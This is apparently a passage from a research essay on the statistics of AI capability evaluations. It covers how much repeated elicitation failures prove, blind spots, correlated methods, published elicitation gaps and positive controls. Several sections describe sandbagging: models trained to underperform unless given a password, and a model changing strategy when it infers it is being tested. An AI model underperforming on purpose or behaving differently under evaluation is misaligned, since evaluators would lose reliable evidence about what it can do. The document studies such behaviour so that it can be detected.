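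Laplace did not give general laws their own prior probability. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that this makes the probability of any such law zero from the outset. Haldane later gave the law a prior probability of its own. An evaluator repeats Laplace's mistake by putting a smooth prior on the success rate with no separate probability that the rate is exactly zero. No number of failures could then convince the evaluator that the capability is absent.

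Laplace's formula is still useful for predicting what happens after release. If the capability is present and n attempts have failed, the probability that the next z attempts all fail is (n + 1)/(n + z + 1). If users make 1,000 attempts with the same method after the evaluator's 20 failures, the probability that all 1,000 fail is 21/1,021, or about 2%. Users would therefore probably elicit a capability that the evaluator missed.

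For large n, the Beta ratio is roughly proportional to n to the power −a, so doubling the number of attempts divides the ratio by about 2 to the power a. The parameter a controls how much prior probability lies near e = 0. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, prove that only the distribution's shape near zero determines the exponent. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same kind of power law under mild assumptions.

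Schaeffer and colleagues also found the pattern in real data. They analysed language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to jailbreak several AI systems with 159 harmful prompts. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Averaged over the problems, it usually fell as a power law, because a few problems had tiny success rates. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, which was jailbroken on every prompt within the sampling budget, so its average fell faster. These data describe variation between tasks, whereas the evaluator is uncertain about one task. But an evaluator who sees a dangerous task as one more draw from such a collection should likewise expect each additional failure to be weaker evidence than the last.

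Repeated failures are much stronger evidence against a capability if the evaluator can rule out very weak elicitation. If e is uniform between 0.05 and 1, the ratio is 0.95ⁿ/(n + 1). A 1,000-fold reduction then takes 56 failed attempts instead of 999, although the evaluator has excluded only the lowest 5% of detection rates. A positive control, a model known to have the capability, can provide evidence of such a minimum.

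### A method that can never succeed

The uniform prior gives no probability to e being exactly zero. If the method has a blind-spot probability w and e is otherwise uniform, the ratio is

likelihood ratio = w + (1 − w)/(n + 1)

Suppose there is a 30% probability that the elicitation method is blind to the capability if the model has it (w = 0.3). Five failures then lower the probability of the capability from 10% to 4.4%, and 20 failures lower it to 3.6%. Even unlimited failures would lower it only to 3.2%. If the capability is present, 20 failures raise the probability that the method is blind to it from 30% to 90%. Failures can never multiply the odds of the capability by less than w, so even a 1% probability of blindness rules out a 1,000-fold reduction in those odds.

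| Assumption about e | Posterior after 20 failures | Attempts to cut the odds 100-fold | Attempts to cut the odds 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.2 | 0.13% | 21 | 31 |
| Uniform from 0.05 to 1 | 0.19% | 26 | 56 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.53% | 99 | 999 |
| Beta(1, 4), with a mean of 0.2 | 1.8% | 396 | 3,996 |
| 30% blind spot, otherwise uniform | 3.6% | Impossible | Impossible |

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same limit in cryptography. The Rabin-Miller test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 repetitions should reduce the error to at most 2⁻¹²⁸, a common security target. But a memory fault could make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of such a fault at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for code that has been in memory for a month. The overall error follows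 the blind-spot formula, with e = 0.75 and w as the chance of a fault. After about 21 repetitions, the fault is the larger risk, and the other 43 repetitions barely reduce the overall error.

A blind spot can also come from how little an evaluator assumes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then adopts the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Suppose an evaluator is 70% sure that e is at least 0.2 and assumes nothing else. The most pessimistic prior puts 70% of the probability at exactly 0.2 and 30% at zero. After twenty failures, the probability of the capability is then 3.3%.

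In the cases so far, more failures never raise the probability of the capability, but they can if the test might be broken. Gunn and colleagues consider a police line-up with a 1% chance of being biased. In a biased line-up, witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. After the first few witnesses all identify the suspect, each additional identification makes guilt less likely, because unanimity suggests that the line-up is biased.

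The same can happen in an evaluation where even a model without the capability should sometimes succeed. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of attempts if it has the capability and on 5%, by luck, if it doesn't. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the testing software is broken, so that every attempt fails. Twenty failures lower the probability of the capability from 10% to 1.7%, but 100 failures bring it back up to 9.1%. By then the software is most likely broken, in which case the evaluator has learned almost nothing about the model.

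### Many attempts or many methods

Suppose the evaluator spreads the same 20 attempts evenly over four methods. If the methods' detection rates are independent and uniformly distributed, five failures with one method multiply the odds of the capability by 1/6, and five failures with each of the four multiply them by 1/1,296. The probability of the capability falls to about 0.009%, compared with 0.53% after 20 failures with one method. It falls further because the first failure with a new method halves the odds, while a twentieth failure with the same method reduces them by about 5%.

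Methods are independent here if learning that one is weak doesn't change the probability that the others are. If the evaluator used 20 independent methods once each, the ratio would be about one in a million. Rewording a prompt 20 times wouldn't justify that figure, because a model that fails one wording for lack of a tool will fail the other 19 too.

Shared blind spots matter even more. Suppose each of the four methods has a 30% chance of being blind, meaning unable to reveal the capability, and e is otherwise uniform. If the blind spots are independent, 20 failures leave the probability of the capability at 0.33%. If the methods are either all blind or all able to reveal it, the probability is 3.2%, the same as after unlimited failures with one method. In an intermediate case, where there is a 10% chance that all four are blind together and the rest of each method's 30% is independent,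 the probability is 1.2%.

Software engineers face a similar problem when they combine techniques for detecting faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, show that the dependence between techniques, as well as how good each one is, affects the value of combining them. Engineers also build systems from several differently designed versions of the same program, so that one can compensate for another's faults. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, report clear evidence that this improves reliability but no agreement about how much. Similarly, four elicitation methods are probably better than one but provide far less certainty than 1/1,296 implies.

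*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how strong such dependence can be. One team trained some language models to underperform on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to find these models. Transcript analysis and prompting did not reliably find them, and in later work neither did prompts written as if by different kinds of user. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every underperforming model.

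*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) divides elicitation methods into those that change only the model's input and those that change its weights. The password-locked models show that these two groups cannot be treated as independent. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning on other tasks failed, as did training the models not to refuse, although both change the weights. Their models are an extreme case, since one team was trying to defeat the other and all the underperforming models came from one base model. Even so, an evaluator should not multiply likelihood ratios across several prompt-based methods without grounds to think that they fail for different reasons.

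Kaur makes a related argument about a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. Evaluators can then learn no more about the model from the test results than they would from knowing which strategy it chose, no matter how many methods they combine.

### When attempts come in clusters

Attempts with the same method can also resemble one another because they share a task or a template. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) applies it to repeated runs of AI agents and defines it as the proportion of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The rest comes from an agent behaving inconsistently on the same task. When ρ is close to 1, running the same task again adds little information.

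The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same cluster. In one of Kaur's examples, a benchmark has 25 prompts in each cluster and a correlation of 0.1, so its effective number of independent prompts is 29% of the actual number.

Repeated samples from one model can be highly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) analysed ten ratings of each item by one language model. On one benchmark, across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between ratings (ρ) ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would have added little, because the effective number of independent ratings cannot exceed 1/ρ.

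This effective number measures how precisely the attempts estimate an average, and it can mislead when evaluators put it into the formula for a null result. For example, a uniform prior for e implies a correlation of 1/3 between attempts, so 20 attempts count as 2.7 independent ones. With the mean detection rate of 0.5, the formula then gives a ratio of 0.15, but the correct ratio is 0.048. Kaur warns that the substitution is only approximate and recommends a beta-binomial model, which amounts to the Beta calculation above with a separate detection rate for each cluster. If the clusters are independent, their ratios multiply, as the ratios for independent methods do.

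### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur gives the most complete account of how much a null result can prove. The paper defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result, within a fixed budget, can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk. Shifts towards elevated risk and shifts towards acceptable risk have separate ceilings. For a benchmark, the strongest evidence of safety is a result with no harmful outputs. Relabelling or regrouping the raw results afterwards cannot raise the ceiling, but a stricter rule for what counts as harm can raise the harm rate and make the category easier to test.

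The main example compares a model with a given harm rate to a model with half that rate, using 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with no harmful responses has a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and cuts the odds of the higher rate almost 14-fold. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

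To reduce the odds tenfold, a benchmark needs 458 prompts at a harm rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. A clean result on 100,000 independent prompts can't halve the odds for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare catastrophic ones. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular biological or chemical risk is that rare, since nobody has reliable figures. A clean result on 520 prompts still puts a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate for prompts like those in the test.

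The paper also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. Kaur reports that at a 1% harm rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output. But both results favour the safer model. With 520 prompts, the riskier model should produce about five harmful outputs and the safer one between two and three, so seeing just one also favours the safer model. At a rate of 0.1%, one harmful output favours the riskier model by a ratio of 1.54 and is stronger evidence than a clean result. A clean result outweighs a single harmful output that points the other way only at rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

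Kaur then extends the analysis to any procedure for eliciting harm. In the formula given earlier, q₁ is the procedure's success rate if the model is dangerous, and q₀ is its success rate if the model is acceptable. How much a failure lowers the odds that the model is dangerous depends on how far apart these rates are. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts at the 0.1% harm rate. If both rates are 0.9, a failure leaves the odds unchanged, even though the procedure nearly always works. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.85, five failed campaigns provide slightly less evidence than one does when q₀ is 0.1.

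A high attack success rate therefore doesn't show that a red team's failure is informative. This matters most for tests of harmful outputs, because a good attacker can get some harmful text from many models. In the present-or-absent model, q₀ is 0, so q₁ alone determines how informative a failure is. Many capability tests fall between these two cases, because a model below the dangerous level may still complete the easier tasks.

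Kaur also insists that evaluators state what they count as a trial. Each prompt is a trial in a fixed benchmark, but an adaptive campaign is a single trial even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, because the expert adjusts each attempt based on the last. An independent repetition has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information. The paper cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts rather than responses, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response, which is the rate that matters after release.

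Kaur acknowledges the work's limitations. The mathematics is elementary and draws on a result from 1983. The harm rates are assumptions, and the benchmarks compared don't all measure the same thing. The limits on what benchmarks can prove assume roughly independent trials, and a better form of adaptive elicitation could overturn them. A clean result is also uninformative about deployment unless the test prompts resemble real use. Kaur found that benchmark prompts differ from ordinary conversations, but had no comparable collection of real attacks.

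The most serious limit of the calculations is that they take both q₁ and q₀ as given. Kaur says that evaluators must estimate these rates and calls the figures for adaptive campaigns illustrative, but the formula doesn't account for uncertainty in either rate. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's case that a model was incapable of scheming also asked whether each result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports their judgements in five categories, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", and gives no point estimates in the main text. Using categories seems wise when nobody has measured the rates.

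Uncertainty about q₁ can greatly change how much repeated failures lower the odds that a model is dangerous. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, five failed campaigns divide those odds by 59,049. But if there is an even chance that the procedure doesn't work on this particular model, so that its success rate would be 0.1 even if the model were dangerous, then no number of failures can more than halve the odds, because the likelihood ratio never falls below 0.5.

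## Setting a prior for elicitation strength

Since so much depends on the chance that a procedure works badly, an evaluator needs evidence for the prior on e. The most direct evidence comes from models retested with better elicitation. If a model scores higher on the same tasks the second time, the first procedure revealed only part of what the model could do, and the two scores put an upper limit on how large that part was.

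The capability θ is at least the new success rate and at most 1. The old procedure's detection rate is its success rate divided by θ, so

old rate ≤ e ≤ old rate / new rate

If a new elicitation procedure raises a model's score from 20% to 50%, the old procedure's e was between 0.2 and 0.4. The upper limit is the ratio of the two scores, and e equals it only if the new procedure drew out everything the model can do, which nobody can check. The lower limit is the old score itself, because the model's true score can't exceed 100%. The two limits are close together when the new score is close to 100%.

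This assumes that the model, tasks, marking and budget stayed the same, and that both scores are success rates. Published cases rarely meet all these conditions.

### Meta's cyber tests

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of security tests from Meta and concluded that current language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. Some tests gave a model a program's source code and asked for an input that would exploit a flaw in it. The model had to reply with that input alone, with no room to reason first.

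Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought Meta's test was unrealistically hard. They let models reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, and their software checked each answer automatically. On the buffer overflow tasks, where the model has to make a program write past the end of a block of memory, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 100%, up from the 5% Meta had reported.

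That comparison suggests an e of at most 0.05, but the 5% score was for one attempt at each task and the 100% score was for up to ten. When Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt, GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% with one attempt and 20% with twenty. Using the new tools, it scored 71% with one attempt and 100% with twenty. The ratio is 0.03 for one attempt and 0.20 for twenty. It rises with more attempts because the score with the new tools soon reaches the maximum while the score with Meta's prompt is still increasing. Even with the same number of attempts, the budgets are unequal, since one attempt with the new tools could run to 16 steps.

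The scores also include half marks for an input whose length falls within a narrow range, and every solution that Glazunov and Brand obtained with Meta's prompt was of this kind. If only complete exploits count, Meta's prompt never succeeded in their reruns. Either a blind spot or a very small e would produce that result.

Their other set of tasks, which asks the model to crash a program, shows a much smaller improvement. The advertised improvement was from 24% to 76%, but GPT-4 Turbo's score in Meta's paper was 16%, not 24%. Glazunov and Brand also added a tool that detects crashes more consistently, which alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 16% to 32% with the old prompt. With the same crash detector in both conditions, the new set-up raised the score from 32% to 36% with one attempt, and from 42% to 76% with twenty. The ratios of the old score to the new are 0.89 and 0.55. The scores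 are proper success rates, because the program either crashes or doesn't. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with the new tools on a single attempt, at 26% against 28%.

The new tools did not draw out everything the models could do. On the buffer overflow tasks, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 26% with twenty attempts, and as much as 72% after Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. On the crash tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 60% to 76% when they doubled the number of steps. So the improved set-up had an e of at most 0.36 in the first case and, if the budget allows the longer runs, at most 0.79 in the second. An evaluator who already supplies good tools should probably give these two figures more weight than the 0.03.

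### Research engineering and puzzle games

RE-Bench is METR's set of research engineering tasks, which human experts have also attempted. Anthropic ran four of them for the system card of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the model averaged 0.24. According to one outside comparison, the previous model, usually called Claude 3.6 Sonnet, scored 0.21 on these tasks with Anthropic's set-up, but METR had earlier obtained 0.51 from it, so the gap between the two organisations' scores for that model was ten times the gap between the two models' scores at Anthropic.

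Anthropic had taken care with elicitation, giving its models tools, refining its prompts by studying failures, and trying techniques such as self-reflection and external memory. It also warned that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" to METR's, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with elicitation.

The ratio of 0.21 to 0.51 is 0.41, but it compares average scores rather than success rates. A score of 0 on RE-Bench matches the solution the model receives at the start, and a score of 1 matches an expert's solution. If the scale had started half a unit lower, the same performances would have given a ratio of 0.70. Because an average score doesn't reveal a success rate, an evaluator who wants a bound on e should choose a level of performance that would be dangerous and count how often each set-up reaches it.

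Google DeepMind's score on its one AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to give the model several attempts. Only the number of attempts changed; the method stayed the same. The lower score understates what the model can do for anyone who can try repeatedly and pick the best result, as most researchers can.

The newest cases come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions. It shows how much the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, can affect a score, although it doesn't test a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the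 score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI measured this itself and had an interest in the higher figure.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that retains reasoning and condenses long histories. Buntz (2026) reported both figures on 3 September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

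The two best scores come from different reasoning-effort settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the developer's own features, a ratio of 0.64. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%, a ratio of 0.18. The standard harness cost more at every setting, so a larger budget doesn't explain the gap. ARC Prize considers the standard harness the fairer way to compare models from different companies. But the score with the developer's features matters more for estimating danger, because attackers may have those features too.

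ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency by comparing the number of moves a model makes with the number people need, so a model could finish every game and still score badly. The ratios therefore don't translate directly into shares of tasks solved.

| Model and test | Old score | New score | Ratio | Why it may mislead as a bound on e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow, 1 attempt | 2% | 71% | 0.03 | Partial credit; longer runs with new tools |
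| GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflow, 20 attempts | 20% | 100% | 0.20 | Partial credit; longer runs with new tools |
| GPT-4 Turbo, crashes, 1 attempt | 32% | 36% | 0.89 | Longer runs with new tools |
| GPT-4 Turbo, crashes, 20 attempts | 42% | 76% | 0.55 | Longer runs with new tools |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet, RE-Bench subset | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.41 | Quality scale; different infrastructure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 0.35 | Efficiency score; developer's own test |
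| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3, maximum reasoning | 62.7% | 98.6% | 0.64 | Efficiency score |

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed "post-training enhancements" and expressed each gain as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. The range of five to twenty times that AISI cites is a figure of this kind. These gains are large, but an evaluator can't convert the range into e without knowing how quickly success on the task rises with compute. Five times the compute might raise success from 5% to 50% on one task and from 90% to 92% on another.

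### Gaps that nobody has closed

Every ratio in the table exists because someone closed a gap, or part of one. This selection distorts the evidence in both directions.

The table makes elicitation look worse than it usually is, because people are more likely to publish a surprising jump in score than a month of work that changed nothing. Suppose 80 of 100 evaluations had an e of 0.9 and the other 20 had an e of 0.2. If other teams repeated all of them with perfect elicitation but published only when the score at least doubled, every published case would have an e of 0.2, even though the average across all 100 was 0.76.

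On the other hand, the largest gaps may be missing from the table. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) found no significant evidence that this Chinese open-weight model had autonomous capabilities beyond those of existing models. That result compares different models, so it gives no ratio for e. It could enter the table only if someone elicited more from the same model. A capability that current methods miss can't appear in the table until someone finds a method that elicits it. The gaps in the table may also be larger than recorded, as the later improvement to Gemini 1.5 Flash shows.

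There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel. AISI has its researchers report negative as well as positive results from elicitation experiments, mainly to avoid duplicated effort. A public log of such results would also help with the publication bias by supplying the missing cases in which extra work gained nothing. It would not reveal the gaps between measured and actual capability that no one has yet closed. To estimate those gaps, evaluators need models whose capability they know in advance.

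The table's seven rows are not independent either. Four come from one team's work on Meta's tests, and the two ARC-AGI-3 rows reflect similar faults in one harness. That leaves only about three separate episodes, far too few to fit a distribution.

### Turning the cases into a prior

The evaluator has to use judgement, and can at least make it visible. Suppose someone is planning a cyber evaluation with ordinary tools and has not yet tried the procedure on a model known to have the capability. They might divide the prior for e as follows:

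- 5% on a blind spot, where e is exactly 0
- 25% on a badly flawed set-up, with e equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2
- 70% on a set-up that works to some extent, with e equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 1

The evaluator based the 25% on the buffer overflow result but set it somewhat lower than that result alone would suggest, because such a dramatic case was likely to be published and because this evaluation supplies the tools that Meta's lacked. Almost no data supports the 5%, and another careful evaluator could choose 1% or 15%.

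With this prior, 20 failed attempts lower the probability of the capability from 10% to 1.2%, compared with 0.53% under a uniform prior. No number of failures can lower it below about 0.55%. Reducing the blind-spot probability to 1%, and adding the difference to the probability of the working set-up, lowers the result after 20 failures to 0.8% and the minimum to 0.11%. An evaluator who publishes the prior should also publish a comparison like this one.

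After 20 failures, almost all of the remaining probability comes from the blind spot and the flawed set-up. How the evaluator spreads the other 70% between 0.2 and 1 hardly matters, because a working set-up would very probably have succeeded by then.

After a partial success, by contrast, the prior probability of very weak elicitation can stop mattering. Suppose that θ can take any value from 0 to 1, with a uniform prior, and that the long-run success rate is 0.2. Since θ can't exceed 1, e must be at least 0.2, which rules out both the blind spot and the flawed set-up. The rest of the prior on e is flat, so the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is 43%, the same as with a uniform prior on e. An evaluator who expects a null result should therefore put the most effort into estimating the chance of very weak elicitation, while one who expects a middling score should focus on how probable moderate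 elicitation is compared with nearly perfect elicitation.

### How much a confident prior decides

Many evaluators have more faith in their methods than a flat prior expresses. One way to represent this is a Beta(5, 1) prior, which has a density of 5e⁴ and a mean of 0.83. The density of θ at a known success rate p is proportional to the prior density of e at p/θ, divided by θ. For Beta(5, 1) this is proportional to 1/θ⁵, and at p = 0.2 the probability of a strong capability is

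P(θ > 0.5) = (2⁴ − 1) / (5⁴ − 1) = 15/624 ≈ 0.024

The uniform prior gave 0.43. Beta(3, 1), which has a mean of 0.75 and lies between the two, gives 0.125. The choice of prior matters even more for a null result. Under Beta(5, 1), 20 failures divide the odds that the model has the capability by 53,130, which lowers a 10% prior probability to about two in a million.

Evaluators can judge these priors more easily by comparing their implications with past cases. At a success rate of 0.2, θ exceeds 0.5 only if e is below 0.4. Before testing, the probability that e was below 0.4 was 40% under the uniform prior and 1% (0.4⁵) under Beta(5, 1). Three of the seven ratios in the table are below 0.4, and a fourth is 0.41. Even allowing for the tendency to publish large gaps, it's hard to justify 1% from this record. An evaluator who wants to use Beta(5, 1) needs direct evidence that their own procedure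 works, such as a good result on a positive control.

### Why more data may not produce agreement

Sharing more results will not settle such differences between evaluators. The statistician Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that Bayesians who don't rule out the truth will eventually learn it from informative signals, so two of them should end up agreeing, but *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that this depends on both people knowing how the signals relate to the truth.

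In the model, two people watch the same endless series of signals and want to learn which of several states the world is in. The assumptions are fairly mild. Both people give every state a positive probability. Given the state, they treat the signals as independent draws with a fixed but unknown frequency. Each person's prior for that frequency has a continuous density that is finite and above zero everywhere, so neither rules out any frequency in any state.

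With two states, A and B, each person's beliefs then approach a simple limit:

final odds of A = prior odds of A × (density of the observed frequency under A / density under B)

Both people eventually learn the frequency from the signals, but each interprets it with their own two densities, which no further signal can change. Neither becomes certain of the state, and they never agree about it unless their priors and densities happen to balance exactly. They still come to agree about what future signals will look like.

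In an evaluation, state A could be "θ is above 0.5" and state B "θ is below 0.5". At a success rate of 0.2, the density ratio is 0.76 for the evaluator with the uniform prior on e, so the score is nearly neutral. For the evaluator with the Beta(5, 1) prior, the ratio is 0.025, so the same score is strong evidence of a weak model. The full condition doesn't hold here, because a success rate above 0.5 is impossible in state B and observing one would establish state A. At any lower rate, both densities are positive and the formula applies.

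Both evaluators started with a uniform prior on θ, so each gave state A a 50% chance. They disagreed about the model only after the test. One of the main results in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the work, is that seeing the same signals can push opinions apart in this way.

Evaluators may still disagree when they are nearly certain about their methods. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for any model in which people are certain how signals work, there is a way to add a vanishingly small amount of doubt that leaves two people almost sure their final beliefs will differ by a fixed amount. In their example, each person is nearly certain of the signal's frequency, but they expect slightly different values. If the frequency matches one person's expectation, that person learns the state. The other sees a frequency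 outside the narrow range they expected, decides that the signals are uninformative, and returns to their prior. If the two began with probabilities of one third and two thirds, their final beliefs differ by at least about a third.

When two people expect different frequencies and their uncertainty shrinks around those values, whether they agree in the limit depends on the tails of their distributions. If the tails are thin, like those of the normal distribution, they do agree, so a small doubt of this kind is harmless. Fat tails, like those of the Pareto or t-distribution, prevent agreement even in the limit. A normal distribution whose spread is itself uncertain gives a t-distribution, so evaluators who are unsure how far to trust their own estimate of e probably have fat tails.

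Acemoglu and colleagues also find that two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they separate. Something similar happens with null results. These fall outside the theorem because an absent capability fixes the success frequency at exactly zero. Suppose two evaluators start at 10% and have uniform priors on e, except that one adds a 1% chance of a blind spot. After 20 failures, they put the probability of the capability at 0.53% and 0.63%. After 10,000 failures, they put it at 0.001% and 0.11%, a hundredfold difference. Early agreement between evaluators is therefore poor evidence that they share assumptions about elicitation.

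### The cost of fixing e at 1

The most common assumption about elicitation, that e = 1, is also the most extreme. Evaluators make it whenever they report a success rate, with an ordinary margin of error, as the model's capability.

Suppose that θ is 0.8 and e is 0.25, and that 80 of 400 attempts succeed. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or 0.02, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.24. The true value of θ is 30 standard errors from the estimate. With 40,000 attempts, the interval would run from 0.196 to 0.204, and the true value would be 300 standard errors away. The 90% interval under a uniform prior on e, 0.22 to 0.92, is wide but contains 0.8.

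If a prior excludes the truth, the posterior concentrates on whichever of the permitted values predict results closest to the actual ones. Robert Berk published this result in 1966, and *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) uses it. Here, with e fixed at 1, the posterior concentrates on θ = 0.2, which predicts the long-run results perfectly.

Scores can contradict a fixed e only when the success rate is higher than e. If an evaluator set e to 0.1 and observed a success rate of 0.2, no θ up to 1 could explain the result, and the evaluator would know that something was wrong. Setting e too high never causes this conflict, so evaluators can sometimes tell from the scores that they were too pessimistic about elicitation, but never that they were overconfident.

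Echenique and Li study the reverse of this mistake, in which people hold a fixed, wrong belief about ability and learn about effort. In one of their examples, a school and employers believe that one student, Alice, has less ability than another, Bob, though the two are equally able. When Alice does better than they expected, they conclude that she is unusually good at studying and keep their view of her ability.

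An AI developer could make the same error. If it is certain that θ is 0.25, it will take a success rate of 0.2 as evidence that e is 0.8, when capability might actually be 0.8 and elicitation strength 0.25. It would then see little reason to improve elicitation. In Echenique and Li's model, too, the mistaken belief affects how closely the evaluator assesses people, and therefore what everyone learns. When people overestimate ability, a small initial error can grow into a large one. Their results concern students and workers who respond to incentives, so only the general mechanism carries over to a language model.

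A little doubt about elicitation helps prevent this. Suppose the evaluator gives perfect elicitation a 95% chance and puts the other 5% on a uniform prior for e. With θ uniform and a long-run success rate of 0.2, the probability that θ exceeds 0.5 is 3.4%, whereas it would be zero if e were fixed at 1. That is still low for a model whose θ is really 0.8, but it may be enough to justify a stronger test, which an evaluator certain of perfect elicitation would have no reason to run.

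## Designing tests that separate capability from elicitation

An evaluator who wants to depend less on a prior for e needs results that θ and e affect in different ways. One option is to measure e on a model whose capability the evaluator already knows. Another is to vary the strength of the elicitation and see how the score changes. Ecologists and medical researchers have developed other designs for counting things that their methods sometimes miss. All of these designs rest on assumptions that an evaluator can't fully check from the results alone.

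### Positive controls

A positive control is a model known to have the capability, so if an elicitation procedure fails on it, the procedure is at fault. If the control would succeed every time under full elicitation, its success rate under the procedure equals e. If its best known success rate is 60% and its success rate under the procedure is 48%, e is 48/60, or 0.8.

In the running case, 20 failures with one method gave a likelihood ratio of 1/21 under a uniform prior for e. Now suppose the evaluator also runs the method ten times on a control with a θ of 1, and it succeeds eight times. Successes add to the first parameter of a Beta prior and failures to the second, so the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), becomes Beta(9, 3). The formula for a null result then gives

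likelihood ratio = B(9, 23) / B(9, 3) ≈ 1/367,000

Without the control, the evaluator would have needed about 367,000 failed attempts on the target to get a ratio that low.

A bad result on the control has the opposite effect. If the method fails all ten times, the prior for e becomes Beta(1, 11), and the ratio for the target's 20 failures is only 11/31, or about 0.35. The evaluator should then repair the method before drawing conclusions from the target's failures.

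All this assumes that the control transfers, meaning that e is the same for the control and the target. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it doesn't, in which case the evaluator knows nothing about e for the target and goes back to a uniform prior:

likelihood ratio = 0.05 × 1/21 + 0.95 × 1/367,000 ≈ 1/420

Nearly all of this ratio comes from the first term, so further runs on the same control would hardly change it. Reducing the chance of non-transfer to 1% would lower the ratio to about 1/2,090. But if non-transfer means that the method can never reveal the target's capability, the ratio can't fall below 1/20.

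| Result on the control | Likelihood ratio of the target's 20 failures | Posterior from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|
| No control, uniform prior for e | 1/21 | 0.53% |
| 8 of 10, certain to transfer | 1/367,000 | 0.00003% |
| 8 of 10, 5% chance that e is uniform for the target | 1/420 | 0.026% |
| 8 of 10, 5% chance that e is 0 for the target | 1/20 | 0.55% |
| 0 of 10, certain to transfer | 0.35 | 3.8% |

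An evaluator can get evidence about whether a method transfers by testing it on many different controls. If the method has worked on all k controls, then by Laplace's rule the chance that it fails on the next model is 1/(k + 2). A 5% estimate therefore requires 18 controls, and a 1% estimate requires 98. Both figures assume that the target is like a random draw from the same population as the controls.

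### Models trained to hide a capability

Evaluators usually know that a model has a capability because some elicitation procedure has already revealed it. Using such models as controls makes elicitation look more effective than it is, because the models that should worry evaluators most, those whose capabilities nobody has managed to reveal, are never included.

Researchers get around this by training "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology. One kind, the password-locked model, does a task well if its prompt contains a password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to measure what the model can do without relying on the elicitation method under test.

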